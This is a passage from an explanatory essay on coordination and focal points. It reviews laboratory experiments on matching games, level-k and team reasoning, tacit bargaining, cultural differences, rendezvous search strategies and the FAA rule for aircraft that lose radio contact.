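In both cities, the pickers' answers were close to random, and people who were trying to match did much better. In Nottingham, most of the improvement came between picking and guessing, where the index rose by 0.78. It rose by only another 0.20 between guessing and coordinating. People there seem to have had a fairly good shared idea of what others would pick, and to have used it. In Amsterdam, guesses were almost as scattered as picks, and most of the rise came when people tried to match, so they must have been using something other than their beliefs about what people pick.

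Two similar questions show how the Amsterdam and Nottingham players differed. In Amsterdam, on a list that included Mannheim, 17% of guesses went to Mannheim, but 44% of the people trying to match chose it. In Nottingham, the list was Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. There, 51% guessed Paris and 61% chose it when trying to match, although a team reasoner might have chosen Calais, the only city on the list that isn't a capital. Bardsley and colleagues took the Amsterdam experiment as strong support for team reasoning and the Nottingham one as support for cognitive hierarchy theory.

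Bardsley and colleagues concluded that the two groups behaved so differently because how people reason depends on the context. Most players in each place had settled on one way of finding the focal point, which worked reasonably well there. The researchers considered this a more impressive skill than either theory describes, because players must somehow judge which kind of reasoning suits the situation.

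That may be right, but the two experiments had different questions as well as different players, so we can't tell from the comparison what caused the difference. Half of the Nottingham guessers expected others to pick Paris, so anyone there who shared that expectation had a good option. The Amsterdam players may have had nothing comparable on their list. Giving both lists to both Dutch and English students would have made it easier to tell whether the people or the cities mattered more.

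The Nottingham result is also weaker evidence against team reasoning than it looks. Team reasoners use the rule that would work best if both players used it. In a group where almost everyone thinks of Paris first, that rule may well be "choose the most famous one", in which case team reasoners would also choose Paris. The Amsterdam result is more informative because Mannheim was unpopular with guessers, so a player making a best reply to a picker would be unlikely to choose it.

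### The descriptions that occur to people

The Mannheim rule is useless to a player who thinks that Mannheim is a capital, or who sees five places in Europe and doesn't think about capitals. In 1993, the economist Michael Bacharach built this limitation into what he called variable frame theory. A frame is the set of descriptions of the options that occur to a player. Players can act only on those descriptions, and they can't be sure which ones have occurred to their partners.

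Suppose two people each have to choose one of ten discs. Three are red and seven are yellow, and one of the yellow ones has a faint scratch. Everybody notices the colours, but only some people notice the scratch. Someone who has noticed only the colours can choose red or yellow, but then has to pick a disc of that colour at random. Two such people will match one time in three if they both choose red and one time in seven if they both choose yellow, so they do better with the rarer colour.

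A player who has noticed the scratch has a third option, which is to choose the only scratched disc. This works only if her partner has noticed the scratch too, which has probability v. If everyone who sees the scratch chooses that disc, she will match with probability v, and if they all choose red instead, she will match with probability 1/3. She should therefore prefer the scratched disc if v is greater than 1/3. So a feature that is easy to miss can be a better focal point than one everyone sees, if it singles out one option while several options share the obvious feature.

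The result is different if the pair do the calculation before either has looked at the discs. Suppose both follow the rule "take the scratched disc if you see it, and otherwise a red one". If only one of them notices the scratch, that person takes the yellow disc, the other takes a red one, and they fail to match. Their overall chance of matching is v² + (1 − v)²/3, which is better than the 1/3 they would get by always choosing red only if v is greater than 1/2. So if v is 0.4, a person who has seen the scratch has reason to choose that disc, although the pair would do better on average if both always chose red.

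In experiments published in 1997, Bacharach and Michele Bernasconi found some support for the preference for rare options. The theory also explains how two people can see the same list but play different games. If a player doesn't notice that an option is unusual, he can't use its rarity as a clue.

But once players think in terms of descriptions, team reasoning is no longer the only explanation for choosing the odd one out. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) consider a more ordinary one, in which a player makes the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. Suppose a player with the Mannheim list sees just two options, "the one that isn't a capital" and "one of the capitals", and thinks her partner is equally likely to choose either. Mannheim then gives her a 1/2 chance of a match. Any particular capital gives her only a 1/8 chance, because her partner has to choose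 a capital and then pick the same one out of four. So she chooses Mannheim without asking what would be best for the two of them.

This argument depends entirely on what the player assumes about her partner. If he were equally likely to choose each of the five cities, all of them would be equally good replies. She has to think of him instead as choosing at random between the descriptions she happens to have in mind, and she has no obvious reason to believe this. Still, some players may reason that way, and they could be among the 44% who chose Mannheim. The Amsterdam results are clearer evidence against level-k theory than for team reasoning.

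### When famous names get in the way

Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, found that people often can't find the odd one out when they need it, depending on what else is on the list. Their participants, undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, each saw a list of two American presidents and one Chinese city. The presidents were either famous (Abraham Lincoln and George Washington) or obscure (James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce), and the city was either Shanghai or the less well-known Tianjin.

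People in the coordinate task got $5 if they and their partner chose the same option. Others picked an option and then earned $5 for correctly guessing what somebody else had picked. A third group looked for the option that was different from the others, and got $5 if they and a partner both chose the one an earlier participant had named as different. Everyone received the options on cards and shuffled them before choosing, so partners could not match by picking the first option, as most of Schelling's respondents seem to have done with Jones and Robinson.

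The table gives the share who chose the Chinese city.

| Options | Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Find the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin, Buchanan, Pierce | 48% | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Shanghai, Washington, Lincoln | 40% | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| Tianjin, Washington, Lincoln | 27% | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Shanghai, Buchanan, Pierce | 71% | 76% | 74% | 94% |

When all three names were obscure, nearly two-thirds of the people trying to match chose Tianjin, and the NCI was 1.41. When all three were famous, choices were spread almost evenly and the NCI was 0.98, about what random choice would give. The list with Tianjin and two famous presidents went almost as badly, at 1.03. Yet 80% of people chose Tianjin when told to look for the one that was different. The players who failed to match could presumably also have seen that Tianjin was different, but most of them chose a president, with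 no way of knowing which one their partner would choose.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that people reason as a team about what is distinct when nothing on the list is prominent, and rely on what they expect others to pick when something is. The results for three famous names don't fit the second claim. Half of the guessers expected others to pick Shanghai, so about half of the people trying to match would have chosen it if they had relied on the same expectations, but only 38% did. They seem to have had no common method. The first claim also has a problem, because Tianjin was already the most common pick and guess among the obscure names. Someone choosing what they expected a picker to choose would also have chosen Tianjin, though this doesn't explain why its share rose from 46% to 64%.

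The more serious finding comes from the list with Tianjin, Washington and Lincoln. That list has the same structure as the Mannheim question, with one obscure and different option among famous ones that resemble each other. In Amsterdam 44% of people chose the obscure option out of five, and in San Diego 22% chose it out of three. Gneezy and Rottenstreich don't dispute the Amsterdam result, but they suspect that even more people would have chosen Mannheim from a list of lesser-known English towns. If so, 44% looks like only a partial success for team reasoning.

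A famous option can interfere by giving players a second plausible rule. A player who thinks of both "choose the most famous" and "choose the one that's different" has to guess which will occur to her partner. When the options were Shanghai and the two obscure presidents, both rules led to Shanghai, and 74% chose it.

### Choosing from a list and choosing freely

Players in Amsterdam, Nottingham and San Diego all chose from a list, but people outside a laboratory often don't have one. Matching might be harder without a list, since there are more possible answers. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, tested this with 100 students at the University of East Anglia in Norwich. There were 16 categories, such as sports, metals and drinks. Each student answered eight questions freely and another eight from lists of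 five options. Each list contained the five most common answers from a pilot study in which people had answered freely.

In 11 of the 16 categories, students matched more often without a list. For sports, a pair would have matched 85% of the time when they could name any sport and 65% when they had to choose one of five. Most of the differences were small, and only two of the 11, for fruit and sports, were statistically significant at the 5% level. For metals, the list clearly helped. Without it, 24% of pairs matched, compared with 57% when students chose from the list, where gold was the favourite. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a short list makes matching much easier, but it doesn't show that free choice helps in general.

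The most common answer also changed in half of the categories. Students who could write any positive number most often chose 1, while those who had to choose from 10, 1, 7, 5 and 2 most often chose 10. This fits Schelling's reasoning about uniqueness, because a list of five numbers has a largest member as well as a smallest. But 10 was also more common than 1 in the pilot study, where there was no list, so 1 is a less reliable focal point than its reputation suggests. Even in the main experiment, only 18% of pairs would have matched when they could choose any number.

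Students who could name any city mostly said London. Those who had to choose from Norwich, London, New York, Tokyo and Birmingham most often chose Norwich, where all the students were.

In a second experiment, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues tried to find out which rules lay behind these choices. They asked people to apply seven rules to the same categories, including "choose your favourite", "choose the least similar" and "choose the best known". They also asked them to apply the rules from the other person's point of view, such as by naming that person's favourite. Any of the seven rules, if everyone had used it throughout, would have produced more matches with a list than without one. But people had done better without a list, so they seem to have used different rules in the two situations. For example, Ford can stand out in a list with Honda, Mercedes, Ferrari and BMW as the only American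 make, but being American doesn't single it out without a list, because there are other American makes.

Hargreaves Heap and colleagues estimated how often people used each rule, and with these estimates they could roughly reproduce the matching rates from the first experiment. But the estimates predicted only a slight advantage for free choice, so a change of rules explains at most part of what they had found.

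### Whether a shared culture helps

The Norwich students all knew they were in Norwich, and probably knew their partners were students there too. People with less in common should find it harder to match. *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (Jackson and Xing, 2014) reports the best-known test of this, an online experiment with over 1,000 people, most of them in India or the United States.

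Their game had three equilibria. In two of them, one player got much more than the other. In the third, both got the same, but the total was slightly smaller. With invented numbers, the players might get 7 and 2, 2 and 7, or 4 each. A pair who want to earn the most together should choose one of the unequal outcomes, but then they have to settle who gets the larger share. The equal outcome avoids that problem but gives them slightly less in total.

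Jackson and Xing found that participants in India chose strategies leading to unequal payoffs significantly more often than participants in the United States, who more often chose the equal split. People were also better at predicting the choices of players from their own country. They coordinated more often and earned more when paired with someone from their own country than with someone from the other.

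This is good evidence that two groups can bring different expectations to the same game, and that they do worse for it when they play each other. It is less clear evidence about focal points of the kind in the Mannheim question, because the players chose between different payoffs, and their ideas about fairness and efficiency may have mattered more than what stood out to them. People who take part in online studies in India and the United States may also differ in income, education and experience of such studies, as well as in culture.

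There is also a statistical reason to expect better matching within groups. Suppose that people have to match on red or blue, and that 90% of one group and 60% of another choose red. Two members of the first group match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two members of the second with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A mixed pair matches with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The average within the groups is 0.67, which is 0.09 more than for mixed pairs. This difference is the square of the gap between 90% and 60%, so it is positive whenever two groups choose with different frequencies. People will then match better on average with their own group, even if nobody considers where their partner comes from.

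Despite that average, members of the second group match partners from the first group more often (58% of the time) than partners from their own (52%). Sharing a culture with a partner helps only if that culture leads its members to concentrate on the same option.

Some cultures might be better at this than others. *Collectivism-individualism* (2020) compared Israeli and Chinese players in games where they had to assign circles to one side or the other without communicating. The Chinese players coordinated better, which fits the idea that people from a more collectivist society pay more attention to what others will do. But the paper acknowledges that the particular games may partly explain the result, and it recommends trying a larger and more varied set. Two countries are also too few to separate the effect of collectivism from that of their other differences.

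Researchers can get round part of this problem by comparing people who live close together. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* describes an experiment with 122 high-caste and low-caste men in ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. Pairs of men repeatedly played a game like the one Lewis's stag hunters face, in which a man lost if he alone took the risk. In earlier experiments, pairs who played repeatedly had almost always ended up at the outcome that was best for both, but the players were all students at American universities. In Uttar Pradesh, high-caste pairs reached that outcome less often than low-caste pairs. The men lived in the same villages, spoke the same language and could see exactly what their partners had done, but the researchers think they differed in how they took a loss that a partner had caused. Someone who sees the loss as an insult may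 want to retaliate, whereas someone who sees it as a misunderstanding can try the risky option again.

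## Two Chicago buildings: when the players want different outcomes

In most of the games so far, a match paid both players the same whichever option they matched on. Outside the laboratory, people often want to meet but prefer different places. Schelling thought a clue could still lead them to the same choice, because the player it disadvantages would rather accept the worse outcome than fail to meet. The answers to his heads-or-tails question with unequal prizes seemed to support this.

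Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested this with two Chicago buildings, the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. People imagined that they and a University of Chicago student would each choose a building to go to, and that both would win $100 if they chose the same one. In other versions, Player 1 got slightly more if they met at the AT&T Building and Player 2 got slightly more if they met at the Sears Tower. Sixty people answered the equal version and 99 answered the version with a one-dollar difference. The prizes were imaginary, so the researchers also ran paid games in classrooms, with the letters X and Y in place of the buildings.

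Crawford (2008) reports the choices by role in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*. In the table, "first option" means the Sears Tower or X, and each pair of amounts lists Player 1's prize first.

| Game | Match on first option | Match on second option | Player 1s choosing first | Player 2s choosing first | Pairs matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, unpaid | $100, $100 | $100, $100 | 90% | 90% | 82% |
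| Buildings, unpaid | $100, $101 | $101, $100 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Buildings, unpaid | $100, $110 | $110, $100 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X or Y, paid | $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| X or Y, paid | $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| X or Y, paid | $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| X or Y, paid | $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

The last column is the chance that a Player 1 and a Player 2 drawn at random made the same choice.

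A difference of one dollar in a hundred reduced matching on the buildings from 82% to about 50%, the rate expected if both players tossed coins. In the paid game, a ten-cent difference reduced matching below that rate. The average player could expect to earn $3.18 when all the prizes were $5, but only $1.90 when one of them rose to $5.10. If both players had ignored the extra ten cents and chosen X, each would have received at least $5, and Player 1 would have received only ten cents less than in her favourite outcome.

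The extra money also can't help the players choose the same building, because each prefers a different one and there is no reason to favour one player's preference over the other's. The Sears Tower was as famous as before, and its fame was still the only thing they could have used to coordinate.

### Why both players gave way

In the $5.10 game, players failed to match because they gave way to each other. Most Player 1s (78%) chose X and most Player 2s (72%) chose Y, which in each case was the option that paid them less. In the games with $6 and $10, most people in both roles chose the option that paid them more, which fits the explanation that each player held out for the bigger prize.

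Crawford and colleagues explain this with level-k theory. They assume that a level-0 player, who ignores the partner, slightly favours the option that pays them more. Suppose this player chooses it 52% of the time (an invented figure).

In the $5.10 game, a level-1 Player 1 expects Player 2 to choose X with probability 0.52, because X pays him more. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 from X and 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45 from Y. She chooses X, since the extra ten cents doesn't make up for the lower chance of a match. By the same reasoning, a level-1 Player 2 expects Player 1 to lean towards Y, so he chooses Y. If these two play each other, each chooses the option that pays the other more, so they fail to match and both get nothing.

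A level-2 Player 1 expects Player 2 to be at level 1, so she chooses Y. A level-2 Player 2 likewise chooses X. Two level-2 players also fail to match, so a pair matches only if one player is at level 1 and the other at level 2. If 70% of people are at level 1 and 30% at level 2, this happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, close to the 38% in the experiment. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* describes this coordination as an accidental by-product of players thinking to different depths, since neither player is looking for an option that both would recognise as obvious.

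When the larger prize is $6, the level-1 players' choices reverse. For Player 1, X is still worth $2.60, but Y is now worth 0.48 × $6 = $2.88, so she chooses Y, and a level-1 Player 2 chooses X. The theory now predicts that 30% of Player 1s and 70% of Player 2s will choose X. The actual figures were 33% and 61%, and they were similar when the larger prize was $10.

To its credit, the theory explains why people gave way over ten cents and held out over a dollar, which neither selfishness nor politeness alone would explain. But it works only if level-0 players choose their own favourite between 50.5% and 54.5% of the time, and there was no independent evidence that they do. It also assumes that level-0 players ignore the labels when payoffs differ even slightly. Crawford says this is only for simplicity, but it means the theory assumes much of what it needs to explain, namely why players were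 no longer drawn to X.

The theory also predicts the building choices less well. One dollar in a hundred is proportionally an even smaller difference than ten cents in five dollars, so Player 2s should again have given way, with only 30% choosing the Sears Tower, but 58% chose it. Those answers were unpaid, so they deserve less weight, but they suggest that people don't always respond to a small conflict by giving way.

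Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, tested whether a $5 prize was too small to make people think hard enough. They ran similar games with prizes a tenth as large and three times as large. Larger stakes led more players to choose the salient label when their prizes were equal, but made no difference to how often players matched when the prizes were unequal.

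The players' matching rates in the unequal games were close to both the level-k prediction and the rate in a "mixed" equilibrium, where each player chooses at random with odds that leave the other indifferent between the options. If the larger prize is a times the smaller, the equilibrium rate is 2a/(1 + a)², which is 50% for prizes of $6 and $5 and 44% for $10 and $5. The players could have reached those rates without looking at the labels.

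### Dividing discs on a table

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, came to a more favourable conclusion about focal points. They presented the conflict as a division of property. Two players saw a grid of squares on a screen, with a "base" for each player and some discs worth different amounts of money. Without communicating, each recorded which discs they claimed. If their claims overlapped on even one disc, neither got anything. Otherwise, each kept what they had claimed.

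The game with two discs of unequal value is another form of the X–Y game. Each player would like the more valuable disc but would rather have the other one than nothing. In some versions, one disc was near each base, so "take the one nearer you" was an obvious rule. In others, the positions of the discs gave no such hint. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) gives the share of the available money that players could expect to win in each version.

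| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Neither disc nearer to either player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Discs worth 6 and 5 create the same proportional conflict as prizes of $6 and $5. In the X–Y game with those prizes, pairs matched 46% of the time, and the presence of X made no difference. On the table, just over three-quarters of the players on each side claimed the disc nearer to them, and they could expect to win 65% of the money.

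A focal point can survive a conflict of interest, but the conflict made this one considerably weaker. Nearness added 38 percentage points when the discs were equal, 16 when they were worth 6 and 5, and 6 when they were worth 8 and 3. At 10 and 1, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The two experiments therefore disagree more about small and moderate conflicts than about large ones.

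### What differed between the experiments

The strength of the clue can't be the whole explanation, unless people would have behaved very differently for real money. Nearness worked better than the letter X when the payoffs were equal, but the Sears Tower was about as strong a clue as nearness. With equal prizes, the Sears Tower produced 82% matching, against 84% of the money for nearness, yet a 10% difference in prizes was enough to wipe out the Sears Tower's advantage.

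The way the experimenters presented the choice may have mattered more. In the instructions reproduced in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix*, the answer sheet repeated both players' prizes next to each option, so someone about to circle X saw "$5 for Player 1 & $6 for Player 2". With the prizes in view, it is easy to compare the two distributions of money and overlook the letter. At the table, the players were deciding which objects to claim, so it was natural to consider where each object lay.

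Nearness also connects each disc with a particular player, so both players can use the rule "the nearer one is yours" to decide who should take what. The letter X has no such connection and favours Player 2 only because of the prizes attached to it. People also use the nearness rule in ordinary life, for instance when two of them reach for the last two plates on a table, so it may have had some authority in the laboratory too.

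An older experiment by the economist Russell Cooper and colleagues, which Isoni and colleagues include in their review, supports this explanation. One outcome paid the first player 600 points and the second player 200, and another outcome reversed the amounts. Players reached the first player's favourite only 19% of the time. This rose to 62% when the first player chose before the second, even though the second player wasn't told what the first had chosen. Moving first seems to have marked out one player as the one who should get more, much as placing the original call marked out who should ring back in Oberlin. This worked even though the players' interests conflicted much more than in the game where the Sears Tower failed as a focal point.

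Players are not always confident enough to use a clue that favours them. In an early bargaining experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, two players divided £10 that they could win only by pooling four aces. When one player had contributed three aces and the other one, a third of those with one ace asked for £2.50. But only 12% of those with three aces asked for the matching £7.50, and about half asked for £5. Similarly, *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) found that people claimed near discs more often than far ones, but some of those whom the positions favoured declined the advantage. A player who gives up an advantage out of modesty can cause coordination to fail as easily as one who refuses to give way.

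None of these comparisons isolates a single cause, because the experiments differed in several ways. A cleaner test would use the same payoffs and the same clue in both formats, and vary only whether players choose a distribution of money or claim an object. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng used both X–Y and disc games in 2019, but to compare individuals with two-person groups that decided together. The groups followed the clue more often, especially when the difference in payoffs was small, so at least some of the failures may come from how individuals reason about the problem.

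### Unequal prizes without a conflict

In the X–Y games, a match always left one player better off than the other. People might have been reacting to this inequality and not to the conflict over where to match. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated the two with their pizza night game. A couple want to eat together at one of two pizza places, and the wife will enjoy the meal more than the husband will wherever they go. The outcome is unequal, but there is no conflict over where to match because neither prefers one place to the other.

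Players agreed more often in this game than when they preferred different outcomes, even if one would get 17 and the other only 4. They still agreed less often than players with equal payoffs. Inequality therefore makes agreement somewhat harder, but Isoni and colleagues conclude that conflict of interest is the main cause of failure.

In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019), Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues told each player only what the discs were worth to that player. This information couldn't help the players coordinate, but they took it into account instead of simply relying on the clue. They claimed the nearer disc even less often than players who knew that their interests conflicted.

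This is a serious limitation for people who have lost contact and are relying on a shared sense of what stands out. Suppose the couple in the department store both know the lifts are the obvious place to meet, but she has heavy bags and the café is a little closer to her. He has to consider whether she will go to the café, and whether she will expect him to go there for her sake, and he may end up at the café while she waits by the lifts. With practice they might settle on one place or the other, but a couple separated for the first time have only one attempt. They would be safer with a rule that also covered who gives way, such as "whoever has less to carry does the walking", provided both had it in mind before they parted.

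## Agreements made before separation: searchers without a common map and aircraft without radio

A couple who plan before they separate can agree on who will search and who will wait. Mathematicians have calculated how much this helps when the two people have almost no other way to coordinate, because they don't even share names for the places where they could meet.

The mathematician Steve Alpern posed the problem in 1976 with telephones. Two rooms each contain n scattered telephones, and each telephone is wired to one in the other room. At each step, a person in each room picks up one telephone and says hello, and the two want to reach each other in as few steps as possible. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2026) point out in *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* that they could equally be looking for each other in the shops of a mall.

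### Why neither player can single out a place

When two people try to name the same positive number, 1 can be a focal point because it means the same thing to both. But the telephones have no numbers. If she counts hers from the door and he counts his from the window, her first telephone is equally likely to connect to any of his. If each starts with their own "number 1", they get through with probability 1/n, the same as if they picked at random.

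In *Learning How to Cooperate*, the economists Haller and Crawford (1990) studied repeated games like this. They allowed only "attainable" strategies. As Goyal and Janssen (1996) explain in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, this means that a player has to treat options alike if nothing distinguishes them in terms that both players share, and that both players have to follow the same strategy if nothing distinguishes their positions.

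The condition about positions can cause trouble even when the options have good names. In an example from Crawford's *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction*, two drivers meet at a junction and succeed if one goes and the other stops. Suppose drivers in a large population copy whatever works. If 70% go, stopping works 70% of the time and going only 30%, so more drivers switch to stopping, until half go and half stop. Half of all meetings then fail. Copying does work when drivers meet head-on along a narrow road and must keep to the same side, as it did for the telephone habits in Skyrms's model. The drivers at the junction, like copies of one AI model that have to choose differently, first need something to tell them apart.

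### How chance breaks the tie

Players who start out alike can become distinguishable by acting at random and observing the results. Suppose two people choose among three places, and after each attempt they both learn where the other went. At first they can only choose at random, and they meet with probability 1/3. If they miss each other, each can now describe the places as "where I went", "where you went" and "where neither of us went". They should both go to the last of these, because they would miss again if both returned to their own first choice or both went to the other's. This is Haller and Crawford's rule for three options. It guarantees that the players meet by the second attempt, and they take an average of (1/3) × 1 + (2/3) × 2 = 1⅔ attempts.

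With only two places, a miss means that both have been visited, so the players have to keep choosing at random. They have a 1/2 chance of meeting each time and need two attempts on average, which makes two options harder than three. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) extends the idea to a much wider class of games, with a procedure in which the players choose so that their history always reduces the remaining symmetry.

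Two people may choose the same place by chance and still not agree about what to do next. Haller and Crawford assume that players who have matched once can keep matching, either by repeating their choices or by both switching every round. Goyal and Janssen object that with two options, both plans are equally good, so one player may repeat while the other switches. Ann and Ben faced the same ambiguity of precedent on the telephone. With three options the ambiguity disappears, because after a match on one place, nothing distinguishes the other two. Anyone who left would risk losing their partner, so staying is the only safe plan.

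Goyal and Janssen conclude that rational players can't create all of their conventions from nothing, and have to start with some convention about how to continue. This seems right about rationality, but it may matter less in practice, because most people who had just found each other would probably stay where they were. People are not especially good at finding the best procedure, though. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence of optimal play only when the experimenters limited both the players' information and the amount of thinking required. Players did not necessarily use the best strategy even when there was only one.

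### What an agreement on roles is worth

In Alpern's problem, the players don't learn where the other has been, so they can't use the trick with the third place. But suppose they talked beforehand and agreed that he would wait while she searched. He stays wherever he happens to be, and she visits all n places in random order. He is equally likely to be in the first place she tries, the second, or any other up to the last, so the average number of steps is

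(1 + 2 + … + n) / n = (n + 1)/2.

If the searchers have agreed on nothing and both choose a place at random at every step, they meet with probability 1/n each time. The average number of steps, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − 1/n)E, because they always use one step and with probability 1 − 1/n must then start again. This gives E = n. With ten places, the agreement reduces the average from 10 steps to 5.5.

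No other agreement could do better, unless it also gave the places common names. Whatever the players do, they are in the same place at any step with probability 1/n, because nothing connects her names for the places with his. Their chance of meeting within k steps is therefore at most k/n. When he waits and she searches, it is exactly k/n, because she never tries the same place twice.

The agreement doesn't mention any particular place, so the couple could make it years in advance and use it in a building that neither has ever seen. An agreement to meet at the café would bring them together faster, but only in a place with exactly one café. They have to remember who waits and who searches. If both wait, they never meet, and if both search ten places in random order, there is a 37% chance that they will visit all ten without meeting.

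### When both have to follow the same rule

Two people who haven't agreed who will wait and who will search can each choose a role at random, but they can't compare their choices. In 1990 Edward Anderson and Richard Weber proposed a strategy based on this. Each player starts at one of n places, chosen at random, and treats it as home. For the next n − 1 steps, the player either stays at home, with a fixed probability, or visits all the other places in random order. If they still haven't met, each chooses again in the same way.

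When n is large, the best probability of staying is close to one quarter. The table shows what happens at that probability in each round of about n steps.

| What the players do | Probability | Chance of meeting in the round | Average steps used in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 1/16 | 0 | n |
| One stays, one searches | 6/16 | 100% | 0.5n |
| Both search | 9/16 | 63% | 0.632n |

When the rows are weighted by their probabilities, the players meet in 73% of rounds and use an average of 0.606n steps per round. They need 1/0.73, or about 1.37, rounds on average, so the expected total is 1.37 × 0.606n, or about 0.83n steps. This agrees with the 0.8289n that Cembrano and colleagues give for the strategy.

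The saving over random choice is smaller when there are few places. These are the average numbers of steps, counting the first visit as step 1:

| Number of places | Roles agreed | Same rule for both (Anderson–Weber) | Random choice at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.57 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.38 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 10 |

With ten places to search, two people who share a good rule but have not assigned roles take 55% longer on average to find each other than two who agreed that one of them would wait.

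No cleverer rule can close the gap for two or three places. Anderson and Weber proved that their rule was the best possible for two places, and Weber later proved it for three in *The optimal strategy for symmetric rendezvous search on K3* (2009), where a player stays at home with probability 1/3. The proof is hard because both players use the same probabilities. If p lists the probability of each possible sequence of moves, and M is the table of meeting times for each pair of sequences, the average meeting time is pᵀMp. This expression has many local minima, where any small change lengthens the average meeting time although a quite different strategy would shorten it. Choosing at random at every step is one of them. Weber found a second table whose entries are never larger than those of M and whose average has no such misleading minima. The lowest average for this table equals the Anderson–Weber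 result, so no strategy can beat that result in the original problem.

With four places, the strategy is no longer the best. Weber described a better one in *The Anderson-Weber strategy is not optimal for symmetric rendezvous search on K4* (2009), and Cembrano and colleagues have now found an improvement for every finite number of places from four upwards. In their version, a player who searches for three rounds in a row begins the third search at the same place as the first two if those began at the same place, and somewhere new if they began at different places. For four places this saves about a thousandth of a step. Nobody knows the best strategy for four or more places, or whether Anderson and Weber's is the best in the limit as n grows.

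Two players following the same rule can't meet nearly as quickly, on average, as players with assigned roles. *Codes, Lower Bounds, and Phase Transitions in the Symmetric Rendezvous Problem* (2016) shows that when n is large, any such rule takes at least 0.638n steps on average, compared with 0.5n when one player waits. It also shows that the best strategy depends on the players' goal. Anderson and Weber's strategy is about as good as any for meeting within n steps, provided the players adjust the probability of staying. But some pairs will be unlucky round after round, and players who need to be almost certain of meeting within 4n steps can do better with a different strategy.

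Cembrano and colleagues mention a suggestion that a survival guide could print a good strategy of this sort for people who get lost. Each reader would still need some reason to think that their partner had read the same guide. If both partners knew of some difference between them, such as which one was older, the guide would do better to print a rule based on it, such as "the older one waits".

### An aircraft loses its radio

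Pilots and air traffic controllers do have a common guide, and their jobs already give them different roles. Under instrument flight rules, a pilot may be flying in cloud, and a controller keeps her apart from other aircraft by issuing clearances. A clearance permits her to fly a given route at a given altitude as far as a point called the clearance limit. If her radio fails, she has to fly on without further instructions, and the controller has to move other aircraft out of her way, which he can do only if he can predict where she will go.

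The American rule for aircraft without radio is section 91.185 of Title 14 of the federal regulations, in the eCFR's *IFR operations*. If the pilot is in weather where she can fly by sight, or reaches such weather later, she must continue by sight and land as soon as practicable. Otherwise she must work out a route, an altitude and a time.

For the route, she takes the first of these that applies:

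1. the route in the last clearance she received;
2. if the controller was steering her by radar, the direct route to the point or airway he was steering her towards;
3. if she has no assigned route, the one he told her to expect;
4. failing that, the route in her flight plan.

She flies at the highest of three altitudes: the one last assigned to her, the minimum for instrument flight on that part of the route, and the one the controller told her to expect.

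Suppose a pilot has filed a plan to fly at 11,000 feet over points A, B, C and D, where D is the start of the approach to her destination. She takes off at 14:20, and the plan gives a flying time of 80 minutes. The controller clears her to fly over A and B as far as C at 7,000 feet. He tells her to expect 9,000 feet later and further clearance at 15:10. Her radio fails in cloud just after she passes A.

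She has an assigned route as far as C, so she follows it. Beyond C she has neither an assigned route nor one to expect, so she follows her flight plan to D. Her altitudes, in feet, are as follows:

| Part of the route | Last assigned | Minimum | Told to expect | Altitude she flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 7,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| B to C | 7,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| C to D | 7,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

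She reaches C at 15:02. Since no approach begins at C, the rule requires her to leave at the time she expected further clearance, so she circles until 15:10. She then goes to D and starts her descent and approach as close as possible to 15:40, her take-off time plus the 80 minutes in the plan.

The controller has the same clearance, chart and flight plan as the pilot, so he can follow the same steps to the same altitudes and times. He doesn't have to consider what she might prefer, or what she thinks he would expect. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Two-way Radio Communications Failure* confirms that controllers will assume she is following the rule.

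Without the rule, she could reasonably have chosen any of three altitudes, and the controller could reasonably have expected any of them. His last instruction was 7,000 feet, he had led her to expect 9,000, and 11,000 was in the plan they both had. Choosing the highest of the three always gives a single altitude, and it also keeps her clear of the ground. Routes have no highest or lowest, so the rule ranks the candidates instead.

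### The same failure under international rules

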